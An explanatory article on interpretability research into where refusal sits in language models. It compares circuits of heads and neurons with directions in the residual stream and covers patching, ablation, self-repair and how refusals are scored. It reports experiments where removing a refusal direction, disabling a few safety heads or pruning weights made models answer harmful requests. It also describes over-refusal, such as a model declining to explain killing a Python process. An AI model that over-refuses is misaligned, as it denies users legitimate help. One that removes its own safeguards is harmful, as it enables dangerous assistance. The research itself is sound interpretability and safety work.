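# Where Refusal Is Located in Language Models: Components or Directions

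## What refusal is and the parts of a model that could carry it

Refusal is the behaviour in which a chat model, a language model trained further to hold conversations, declines a request instead of carrying it out. Developers train models to refuse mainly to stop them from helping with harmful tasks. A single word can determine whether a model refuses. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses a pair of prompts that ask how to make something from everyday items, with the word "bomb" in one and "model" in the other. A chat model typically refuses the first with a sentence such as "I can't provide information on creating harmful or dangerous items" and answers the second with instructions.

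Researchers disagree about what in a network makes it refuse a harmful request. Some look for a circuit of particular components, attention heads and neurons, that respond to harmful words in a request and push the output towards a refusal. Others study the numbers that pass between components and describe refusal as a direction in the space of those numbers, regardless of which components produce it. In the best-known result of this second kind, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) switched refusal off and on in 13 open chat models by removing or adding one direction.

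Models also decline for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes among these requests that leave out necessary information, requests for things a text model cannot do, such as drawing a portrait, and requests that treat the model as a person. Models sometimes over-refuse, turning down harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a version of Llama 2 answered the question "How can I kill a Python process?" by saying that it could not assist with illegal or harmful activities. The test set *XSTest* (2023) contains ten types of these clearly safe prompts, alongside unsafe ones. Most experiments on the location of refusal compare plainly harmful requests with plainly harmless ones, so their findings may not apply to the other cases.

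### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current chat models, receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice, once from its attention sublayer and once from its MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network). Leaving out a normalisation step, the update is

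m(l, i) = x(l, i) + Attn(x(l, 1), …, x(l, i))

x(l+1, i) = m(l, i) + MLP(m(l, i))

where x(l, i) is the residual stream at position i on entering layer l, and m(l, i) is the same stream halfway through the layer. After the last layer the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing of its own. Components read from it and write to it, and what one component writes stays there for later ones to read unless another component cancels it.

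An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work independently and whose outputs add up. A head moves information from one token position to another. Its output at position i is

h(i) = W_O W_V Σⱼ A(i, j) x(j)

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The QK circuit of the head computes those shares, by comparing a query vector from position i with a key vector from each earlier position. The OV circuit, the matrix product W_O W_V, fixes what the head copies from the positions it attends to and in what form it arrives. The two are separable: a head can change where it looks without changing what it would copy, and the reverse.

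MLP neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron has an input vector u and an output vector v. It computes an activation a = σ(u · m), where σ is a simple non-linear function, and adds a·v to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares the two vectors to a memory entry, with u as the key that matches some pattern in the input and v as the stored value.

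Chu and colleagues draw out a consequence of this for the bomb prompt. A neuron works at a single position, so it cannot compare tokens or identify the harmful one. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the runs on the two prompts are identical until the word that differs. Only attention heads can carry the difference from that word to the last position, where the reply begins. Heads must therefore take part in refusal, though the number involved could be a handful or hundreds.

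The account in terms of directions starts from the stream instead. A direction is a vector r of length one, and the projection r·x is how far an activation x extends along it. There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged (Elhage and colleagues also observe this). The model could represent a property of the text along any direction, and it may represent more properties than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition.

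*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) divides the claim that a property is "represented as a direction" into three claims. The subspace claim is that pairs of inputs that differ in the property, such as "bomb" and "model", all differ along the same line. The measurement claim is that a linear probe, a classifier that only takes a weighted sum of the activations, can detect the property. The intervention claim is that adding a vector changes the property. Earlier theoretical work showed that the three are equivalent under a suitable inner product, but only at the last layer. Experiments on refusal usually act on middle layers, where each claim needs separate evidence.

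Not every property is represented as a single direction; language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. Results also depend on how the property is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. So a poor result for one definition of refusal would not rule out a direction for a slightly different one.

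### Tools for finding and testing a location

Most work on refusal directions begins with difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the stream at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean(x on harmful prompts) − mean(x on harmless prompts), r = d / |d|

This subtraction doesn't isolate refusal, because harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in topic and tone, and d picks up whatever differs consistently. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem that a direction taken from a finite set of contrasting examples may also carry factors that happen to occur with the intended one. Arditi and colleagues concede that their refusal direction could stand for "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept with a simple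 name. Using prompts that differ in only one word removes much of the difference in topic, but harm and refusal still change together.

Given r, two operations test it. Removal by projection,

x' = x − r(r·x),

deletes the part of an activation that lies along r and leaves the rest alone. Steering,

x' = x + αr,

adds a chosen amount α. In two dimensions, with r = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), removal gives (0, 4) and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). If refusal fails when the direction is gone, that is evidence that refusal needs it. If harmless prompts draw refusals when the direction is added, that is evidence that the direction suffices.

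The corresponding test for a component is ablation, which replaces the output of a head or neuron with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see how the model's behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for an activation. The paper on the software library *reward-lens* (2026) warns that zeroing, by construction, puts the network into a state outside its normal range. The same worry applies to removal by projection, which sets r·x to zero, because r·x may not be zero on harmless prompts.

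Activation patching avoids invented values. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. With the bomb prompt as the reference, patching works in two directions:

- Denoising copies an activation from the bomb run into the run with the harmless word. If the model now refuses, that activation was sufficient to produce refusal.
- Noising copies an activation from the harmless run into the bomb run. If the refusal disappears, the original activation was necessary.

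A denoising result doesn't imply the corresponding noising result, or the reverse, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two toy circuits. In the first, refusal requires both head A and head B. Noising either head breaks the refusal, but denoising only one has no effect because the other still carries its harmless value. In the second, either head is enough to produce refusal, so denoising either one has an effect, while noising only one doesn't because the other still works. Real networks contain something like this second circuit in the form of backup heads, which become active when another head fails. In one study, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head could look less than a third as important as it was.

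A late component can also look sufficient merely because its output in the bomb run already contains the results of everything upstream. Copying that output restores the refusal even if the decisive step came ten layers earlier. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last position just before the output always restores the next token.

Patching can test both components and directions. An experimenter can patch a head, a neuron, the whole stream at one position, or only the part of the stream that lies along a direction. Patching is more realistic than steering because it inserts values that the network itself produced, while steering with a large α may push the stream to a state that no prompt would produce. All these results depend on the prompts. Patching with the bomb pair finds what handles the difference between those two words, but it can't detect anything both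 runs share, such as whatever recognises that the user is asking for instructions.

### How researchers score a refusal

Every statement that an intervention "reduced refusal" rests on a score, and the common scores measure different things.

The oldest way to detect refusals is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. The replies it flags are usually refusals, but it misses many others. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 responses from 32 models. A standard phrase list was correct in 93.0% of the cases it flagged but missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language, and its overall agreement with the annotators was 77.5%. Joad and colleagues report 90.0% agreement on responses to XSTest prompts, but they had excluded the roughly 11% of responses on which their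 human annotators disagreed, typically partial answers or requests for clarification. Phrase matching can also mislead in tests of interventions, because if an intervention breaks the model and it produces gibberish, the measured refusal rate falls.

Patching experiments need something finer than yes or no, and cheaper than writing out a full reply thousands of times. They often use a logit gap at the first token of the reply:

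gap = logit(refusing token) − logit(complying token)

Arditi and colleagues use a measure similar to the logit difference for quick checks. They sum the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal and take log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the sum. The logit difference is useful because it is almost a linear function of the residual stream, so researchers can divide it among the components that wrote to the stream. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives, with a caveat. The refusing token starts far ahead on a harmful prompt, so any damage that makes the model less certain in general will narrow the gap and make the damaged component look as if it had carried refusal. Researchers can catch this by checking the two logits separately.

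The other weakness is that a single token may be weak evidence of refusal. For the Gemma and Llama 3 models, Arditi and colleagues count only "I" as a refusal token, but a helpful reply can also start with "I". In ten completions that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines, "sorry" is the third token and "cannot" or its equivalent is the seventh. Scoring a whole phrase helps somewhat. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of "I can't", a phrase that accounts for about 88% of one small Llama model's refusals. However, ranking prompts by this probability predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) instead average the logit gap over every position in the reply where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens.

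The remaining option is to have another model judge the full reply. Joad and colleagues found that WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals among other things, agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Other judges, such as the Llama Guard series, classify whether a reply is *harmful*, which is a different question from whether it is a refusal. A useless or incoherent answer to the bomb prompt is harmless without being a refusal. A needless refusal of a safe question is also harmless, so a harm judge is little use for measuring over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tried a harm judge on XSTest, and for fine-tuned models it usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching did. Judge models can also decline to give a verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one declined a quarter of the items in a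 relevance task, while another given identical prompts declined none.

These differences make it hard to compare the two accounts' results directly. A study of heads may report a change in a first-token gap, while a study of directions may report a change in the share of full replies that count as refusals, but a large change in the gap can leave every reply the same.

### Four meanings of "located in"

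The claim that refusal is located in some part of a model can mean that the part writes the refusal signal, that it reads the signal, that refusal can be decoded from it, or that intervening on it changes whether the model refuses. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Studies of components mostly concern the first two and studies of directions mostly concern the last two, so they can locate refusal in different places without contradicting each other.

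Information about refusal is readable at a place in the model if a probe can predict from the activations there whether the request is harmful or whether the model will refuse. Readability is the easiest property to show and the least informative. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a signal that a head adds in layer 10 usually remains readable in later layers, including those that do nothing with it. A model may also hold information that its refusals never use. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a probe could recover moral content from the activations of the open model OLMo-3 with 100% accuracy at every stage of training examined. But copying larger and larger slices of that content between matched requests affected refusal no more than copying a single harm direction did. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal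 lay outside the moral content. The test covers one model and 42 pairs of requests, and a comparable check on a Llama model suggested the opposite.

A component writes refusal if its output o has a large projection r·o on the refusal direction r. The projection of the whole residual stream is the sum of these contributions, so we can rank heads and neurons by their share. This ranking favours components at the end of a chain. It misses a head that attends to the word "bomb" and influences a later head along some other direction, even if the model would not refuse without it.

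A component reads r if its output changes when the projection on r changes. An attention head can do this through its QK circuit, by attending to different tokens, or through its OV circuit, by copying something different. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues steered three models while holding all attention shares at their unsteered values. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance, so the added vector must have acted almost entirely through routes other than QK.

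*Where an intervention works.* Refusal can be located at a place where changing the activations changes whether the model refuses. This may be the only sense that matters to someone who wants to control a model, but it does not establish that the model's ordinary refusals arise there. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* shows how far the two can differ. Steering along a harmfulness direction could lead models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal directly, without changing the model's judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. The refusal rate alone would not have distinguished these effects.

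## How the two descriptions relate mathematically

Heads and neurons affect refusal by adding vectors to the residual stream, and the projection onto a refusal direction measures the sum of those vectors along that direction. The component account therefore lists the individual contributions to the total that the direction account measures. This relationship does not by itself show that either account is right.

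### From component outputs to a projection

Since the stream x at a token position is the sum of the token's initial vector e and the outputs o₁, …, oₙ of earlier components, its projection on r is

r·x = r·e + r·o₁ + r·o₂ + … + r·oₙ

If r·x is 10 on a harmful prompt and one head has r·o = 2, that head supplied a fifth of the projection. Components can also have negative terms, which push against refusal. Arditi and colleagues called this direct feature attribution and used it to find the heads that contribute most to their direction.

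Removal by projection splits up in the same way:

x − r(r·x) = [e − r(r·e)] + [o₁ − r(r·o₁)] + … + [oₙ − r(r·oₙ)]

Deleting r from the stream at one point therefore gives the later layers the same input as deleting it from the initial vector and every earlier output, provided those outputs otherwise keep their values from the original run.

The proviso matters in practice. If an experimenter deletes r from each output while the model runs, a head in layer 10 receives a stream that already lacks r, and it may produce a different output than before. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) intervene this way on individual attention and MLP sublayers and warn that changing one component can cause others to compensate. In one case, the match is exact without the proviso. Arditi and colleagues prove that deleting r at every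 layer and position is equivalent to preventing every component from writing along it.

### Where normalisation and non-linearity interfere

Components do not read x directly. In most current models they read a normalised version, which divides the stream by its root mean square

σ(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

and then applies fixed learned weights. Since σ depends on the whole stream, deleting one part of it rescales all the others. Take x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0) again. Scaled to length one, x is (0.6, 0.8). After removal of r it is (0, 1), so later layers receive a second coordinate that is 25% larger, although the intervention never touched it. In a stream with thousands of dimensions the change is usually much smaller.

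Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis, on the grounds that everything in it except the variable scale can be merged into neighbouring weights. The scale can still matter when researchers ablate a component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

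Here S and S′ are the scale factors before and after the ablation, and Δdirect is the change in what the head itself adds to the logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 1, and S/S′ is 1.02 because the stream shrinks slightly. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82, so about 18% of the head's contribution seems to have come back, even though no other component compensated for the ablation. For a GPT-2 model, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that estimates which treat normalisation as linear missed the heads' true direct effects by 49% on average, and that the error was zero in a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

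Non-linearity inside the components is a bigger obstacle. Adding a vector v to the stream at one layer changes what every later attention and MLP sublayer computes, so the change in the stream ten layers later is not just v. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point and concludes that the additive form guarantees nothing about the effects of an intervention. So r·o describes what a component contributed in one run, but doesn't predict the effect of removing it.

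### Ten heads and one direction

The two kinds of experiment can give results that look different. For example, in a hypothetical model, ten heads each write 1 unit along r when the prompt is harmful and nothing when it is harmless. Later layers produce a refusal whenever the total exceeds 4.

| Run | Total along r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 10 | Refuses |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | Complies |
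| Harmless prompt, five heads patched in from the harmful run | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmful prompt, the same five heads removed | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmful prompt, six heads removed | 4 | Complies |
| Harmful prompt, r removed from the stream | 0 | Complies |

A study of components would find that any five heads are sufficient for refusal, but no particular five are necessary. There are 252 ways to choose five heads, so two teams could publish sets with no head in common and both be right. A team that ablated one head at a time would find no change in behaviour, because 9 is still well above 4. A study of directions would find that r is both necessary and sufficient. All these findings are true of the same model, so they don't conflict.

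Real models may have something like this threshold. The sublayers that Siu and colleagues selected supplied only 50–63% of the refusal direction, yet deleting r from their outputs had 88–101% of the effect of deleting it from the whole stream.

Now suppose heads 6–10 write along another direction s, at right angles to r. A harmful prompt produces 5 units along each direction, written (5, 5). The effect of removing r depends on how the later layers combine the two amounts.

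Suppose the model refuses when the amounts of r and s sum to more than 4. Removing r leaves (0, 5), and the model still refuses. A single direction, (r + s)/√2, does control refusal here. Difference in means would find it because the average harmful prompt contains equal amounts of r and s. Removing this direction brings the sum to zero on every prompt.

Suppose instead that they refuse when *either* amount exceeds 4. Removing (r + s)/√2 still prevents refusal on an ordinary harmful prompt, where the stream goes from (5, 5) to (0, 0). On an unusual prompt, however, heads 1–5 might write 2 units each and heads 6–10 nothing. Removal then turns the stream from (10, 0) into (5, −5), and the 5 units along r are enough for a refusal. An experimenter who tested only ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that one direction carries all refusals. The choice of heads also matters now, because only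 two of the 252 sets of five are sufficient on the ordinary prompt: heads 1–5 and heads 6–10. Directions that are not at right angles, as superposition implies, would complicate this further.

### Self-repair

In the invented model, refusal survives the loss of five heads because the others were already writing more than enough to produce refusal. Real models also show self-repair, in which later components change their outputs after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Backup heads are one form of self-repair.

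*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this by comparing two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual sentences. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token while all other outputs stay fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenters replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let everything later recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also damage later layers.

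Two changes accounted for the gap. In their examples, after they ablated an attention layer, a later one contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it had not learned to compensate that way.

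Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads, several model families and ordinary text. Repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. On some tokens almost none occurred, and on others the model overcorrected and did better than before. As a rough guide, they attribute repair of about 30% of a head's direct effect to the change of scale in the final normalisation. Another part came from small sets of neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds x to a logit and such a neuron responds with −0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the other 0.7x looks like repair. In a task where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name, *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already traced 39% of the self-repair to two heads that suppress in a similar way.

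This cancelling may explain much more of self-repair than earlier work suggested. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four chat models judge statements true or false while they varied the signal in one or two important neurons. A setting of λ = 1 left the signal as it was, 0 removed the difference between true and false, and −1 gave the neurons their values from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later neuron, or of another direction in a component's weights, followed a straight line:

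E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that switches on after a loss would instead give a line that is flat at first and then rises. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength even without ablation. Slope size also correlated with how closely the component's input weights matched what the important neurons write (rank correlation 0.73). However, the researchers picked these directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of opposing to supporting components may not hold elsewhere.

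*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of the name-completion task. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of that head in the intact model. They therefore rank heads by how much the effect of removing them grows once the main heads are gone. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues found seven heads in the same circuit that follow their straight-line law, all opposing the signal, so how many backups are dormant remains disputed.

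These experiments measured factual recall, name completion and next-token prediction, and the amount of self-repair in refusal could be quite different. Any self-repair would affect the two kinds of refusal experiment unequally. Suppose the ten heads are followed by a backup that writes 5 units along r whenever the total it receives is below 6. Removing six heads leaves 4 units, the backup raises this to 9, and the model still refuses. It also refuses if r is removed only at a single point before the backup, because the backup then writes 5 units. Removing r at every layer prevents refusal because it also deletes the backup's output along r. A direction can therefore look more important than any set of components partly because the usual intervention on it also removes the repair.

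*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) reports measurements that fit this pattern. On harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal log-odds at the first token of the reply averaged 4.94. Removing the refusal direction at layer 15 reduced the average to −4.06, and removing it at all layers reduced it to −12.64. Components after layer 15 evidently write along r, but they may also do so in ordinary runs, in which case this is not self-repair.

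### What would show that the accounts agree

The additive identity holds for every vector, so it is not evidence that the two descriptions agree. If we replace r with a random direction, the projection is still the sum of the components' projections, and some head still ranks highest. We can therefore always list the heads that write most along r, whether or not they have anything to do with refusal.

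The two accounts agree in substance only if two conditions hold. First, components found without using r, for instance by patching heads between the bomb prompt and its harmless counterpart, must write much more along r than other components do. Second, intervening on those components alone must reproduce the effect of adding or removing r. The sets that Siu and colleagues found satisfy only the second condition, because the first stage of their search chose components by their effect on the projection. As a control, they deleted r only from the components left out of each set. This did almost nothing in two models but still had a noticeable effect in Qwen3-4B, even though the selected set reproduced 90.9% of the full effect, which suggests redundancy like that in the ten-head model.

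The accounts would disagree if particular components matter for reasons that their output along r does not capture. Several experiments could reveal this:

| Experiment | If only the amount of r matters | If the particular components matter |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the chosen heads into a harmless run, but delete the part of their output along r | Complies | Refuses |
| Add r to a harmless run and leave the heads' own outputs alone | Refuses | Complies |
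| Patch in different components that supply the same total along r | Refuses as often as with the chosen heads | Refuses less often |
| Ablate the chosen heads in a harmful run, then restore only the projection on r | Refusal returns | Refusal stays lost |

Arditi and colleagues' results on adding r already favour the left-hand prediction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu have come closest to the restoration test. They ranked about 261,000 connections between components before layer 15 by their estimated effect on the projection on r. Ablating the top 3,000 lowered the refusal log-odds from 4.94 to −9.73, while ablating random sets of the same size left them at 4.55 or above. They then restored only the projection on r at layer 15, at every token of the prompt. The log-odds rose to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss, so almost everything those connections contributed to the start of a refusal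 passed through one number per token.

A working steering direction does not guarantee this result. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran a related test on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by copying parts of the stream from a run with a non-sycophantic instruction. Copying only the projection on the sycophancy direction removed 29.7% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers, while copying everything except that projection removed 48.5%.

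The refusal result is still not independent confirmation, because r guided the search. It ranked connections by their effect on the projection, using a run with r deleted throughout as the comparison. A search that compared ordinary harmful and harmless prompts might also find components that influence refusal without going through r, and the 94.2% figure does not rule them out.

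## Experiments that patch or remove heads and neurons

Before contributing to the single-direction result, Arditi and Obeso (2023) searched for refusal components without a direction to guide them. In *Refusal mechanisms*, they studied Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, using 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests. Each request began "Tell me how to make a" and ended with an object such as a bomb or a pie. They copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones and measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the last token of the prompt.

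They began by copying the whole residual stream at one layer and position. This had a large effect at the object's position in early layers, where it more or less turns the pie into a bomb, and at the last position in late layers, where the stream already holds the decision. More surprisingly, copying the stream in layers 5–15 also had an effect at a bracket that belongs to the chat format and comes after the request. The model then refused to explain how to make a pie and called pies harmful or illegal. Since it still recognized the object as a pie, the copied signal seems to carry harmfulness separately from the topic.

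Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5–10, and six heads contributed most. Copying their outputs alone produced a partial refusal. The model offered to help, warned that it could not give a recipe with illegal ingredients such as drugs, and then began to list ordinary ones. It refused outright only when Arditi and Obeso doubled the six outputs. Doubling makes this test closer to steering than to patching, so the six heads are sufficient for refusal only in a weaker sense.

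In the comments under the post, Arditi and Obeso said they had also tried the reverse experiment on harmful prompts. They replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt and, separately, ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. They concluded that other pathways can trigger refusal and that the six heads are not necessary for it.

A direction taken from the same heads could both induce and suppress refusal. For each head, they subtracted the average output on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then averaged the six resulting vectors, which were similar. Adding this vector to the stream at the bracket in layers 5–10 made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie. Subtracting it there suppressed the refusal of a harmful request. Subtraction probably worked because, at several layers in a row, it can also cancel what other components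 wrote along the same direction, whereas ablation removes only what the six heads wrote. The evidence is thin because it consists of sample replies to one kind of sentence, with no refusal rates, although preliminary tests found the same four heads with every prompt template they tried.

### Safety heads and safety neurons

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues reported almost the opposite for the same model. When they disabled only the most important of its 1,024 heads for each request, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4% to 64%.

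They chose heads with two scores. The score for a single request is the change in the next-token probabilities when a head is disabled. They assumed that an aligned model refuses so consistently that any change is a move towards answering. For the score for a whole dataset, they found the main dimensions along which the last layer's activations vary across all the harmful requests, then measured how far disabling a head rotates those dimensions. They used this second score to build groups of up to five heads, adding one at a time. Disabling a group of three raised the share of harmful requests answered to 72%. As a check, they disabled each of the 1,024 heads in turn, and most made almost no difference. Accuracy on ordinary question-answering tasks fell only slightly.

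Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways. The first flattens the QK circuit, so that the head attends equally to every token so far while its OV circuit still copies. The second leaves attention alone and shrinks the head's output almost to zero, which is close to the usual ablation. With heads chosen for a whole dataset, flattening raised the share of requests the model answered by 68 percentage points on one test set and 63 on another, averaged over groups of one to five heads. Shrinking the output raised it by 2 and 0 points. Zhou and colleagues infer that the heads matter because they extract harmful content from the prompt, and suspect that redundancy hides the effect of shrinking. The contrast was much weaker on Vicuna-7b, another chat model built on Llama 2, where flattening raised the share by 11 and 33 points and shrinking raised it by 13 and 8.

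A later study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), also found that a model's safety depended heavily on a small number of heads. It selected heads by how far their outputs lie along the refusal direction.

Other groups looked for neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training. They taught Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them further to prefer harmless replies. They scored each neuron by the typical difference between its activations in the two versions on the same text. To test the highest-scoring neurons, they ran both versions while the less safe one wrote its reply, and at every token they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the safer version.

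Patching about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% depending on the model, restored over 90% of the gain in safety. For Llama 2, a model that scores replies for harm (lower is safer) gave −2.4 before safety training, −11.8 after it, and −12.0 when the neurons were patched into the version from before safety training. Patching random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect. When the training was repeated five times with different random seeds, the selected sets overlapped by more than 95%.

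This is good evidence that the selected neurons suffice to transfer the trained behavior, but it doesn't show that refusal is located in neurons rather than heads. Chen and colleagues' training only rescaled activations in the MLP layers, so it couldn't modify the attention heads. Their score also measures harm, not refusal. The output vectors of the top neurons had no obvious connection to refusal. Some promoted words for food, and others promoted conjunctions or closing brackets. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness, and patching in their activations from a model trained for helpfulness made Llama 2 more helpful and less safe.

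Studies define "neuron" differently. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, use it to mean a single entry in a weight matrix. They estimated how much each entry matters for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then selected those that matter only for refusing. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, these made up about 3% of the weights, or roughly 200 million entries in the smaller model. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tasks changed little. Removing the entries that mattered least for safety slightly improved the model's resistance to attacks, which suggests that pruning does not in itself destroy refusals.

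Wei and colleagues ran a parallel analysis on "ranks", the rank-one pieces that add up to a weight matrix. In their decomposition, each piece writes along a single output direction, so removing one stops the matrix from writing along that direction. The experiment therefore falls between ablating a component and removing a direction. About 2.5% of the pieces mattered for safety and were separate from general ability, which is many more than one direction per matrix. Later fine-tuning could still undo the safety training when the safety-critical weights were frozen, so the model could apparently acquire ways around them.

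Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, used ablation to select neurons. They set each neuron's parameters to zero and kept only the neurons for which this changed the output by more than a threshold on every harmful query in a collection. These neurons made up less than 1% of the model. Requiring an effect on every query excludes neurons tied to one topic, such as weapons or fraud, even if refusals on that topic depend on them. The threshold applies to any change in the output, so a neuron could also pass because it affects how the model words its refusals. The next study showed that whether a model refuses can be separated from how it words the refusal.

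### Fifty neurons that set the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, rank neurons by comparing two runs of a model, one on a harmful prompt and one on a copy with the harmful keyword misspelt. The measure of refusal is the logit gap at the first token of the reply, here called F and averaged over several refusing and agreeing tokens. A neuron n gets the score

I(n) = c(n) · Δa(n)

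where Δa(n) is the change in its activation between the two runs and c(n) is how far one unit of activation moves F through the neuron's own output. If c(n) is 0.5 and the misspelling lowers the activation by 2, the score is −1, meaning that this neuron accounts for a fall of about 1 in the gap. A neuron needs both a response to the keyword and a direct influence on the first token to rank highly.

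The second requirement biases the search towards later layers. An early-layer neuron that activates on the word "bomb" and influences refusal through later components would have a small c(n), however much refusal depended on it. In Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 350,208 MLP neurons, the top 50 neurons all lie in the last fifth of the layers.

On the 16 prompts that Liu and colleagues used for the search, setting these 50 neurons to zero reduced the gap by 64%. Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%, and zeroing 50 from early layers changed it by 0.7%. Patching the activations of the 50 selected neurons from harmful runs into harmless ones reproduced 89.5% of the gap and made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested. On 200 new harmful prompts, zeroing the 50 neurons reduced the gap by 56.6%. The reduction on those prompts was 1.8% with 10 neurons, 39.7% with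 20 and 71.3% with 200, so no single neuron or handful of neurons accounts for most of the effect.

The full replies show that the 50 neurons mostly determine how the model declines, although the gap alone suggests that they largely control refusal. On 520 harmful prompts, ablating them changed the format of the reply in 80% of cases, but the model gave harmful help in only three cases, each time with a disclaimer. In 57% of cases, it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, followed by a discussion of the consequences. In another 18%, it gave hedged replies that were hard to classify.

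The warnings persisted after the ablation of 500 neurons, and beyond about 200 the model also began to argue against the premises of harmful requests. Liu and colleagues interpret this as three layers of safety: a thin refusal template from safety training, then warnings learned in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), then factual knowledge. The experiments support the first layer well. The rest is more speculative, because removing neurons can show that the warnings don't depend on those neurons but not where the warnings come from.

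For requests about suicide, only 66% of the top neurons were among the general 50, and the most important general neuron was not even in the top 500. Ablating the general set changed 7 of 17 replies about suicide from unclear to a definite refusal. In these cases, the "refusal neurons" were apparently softening the reply.

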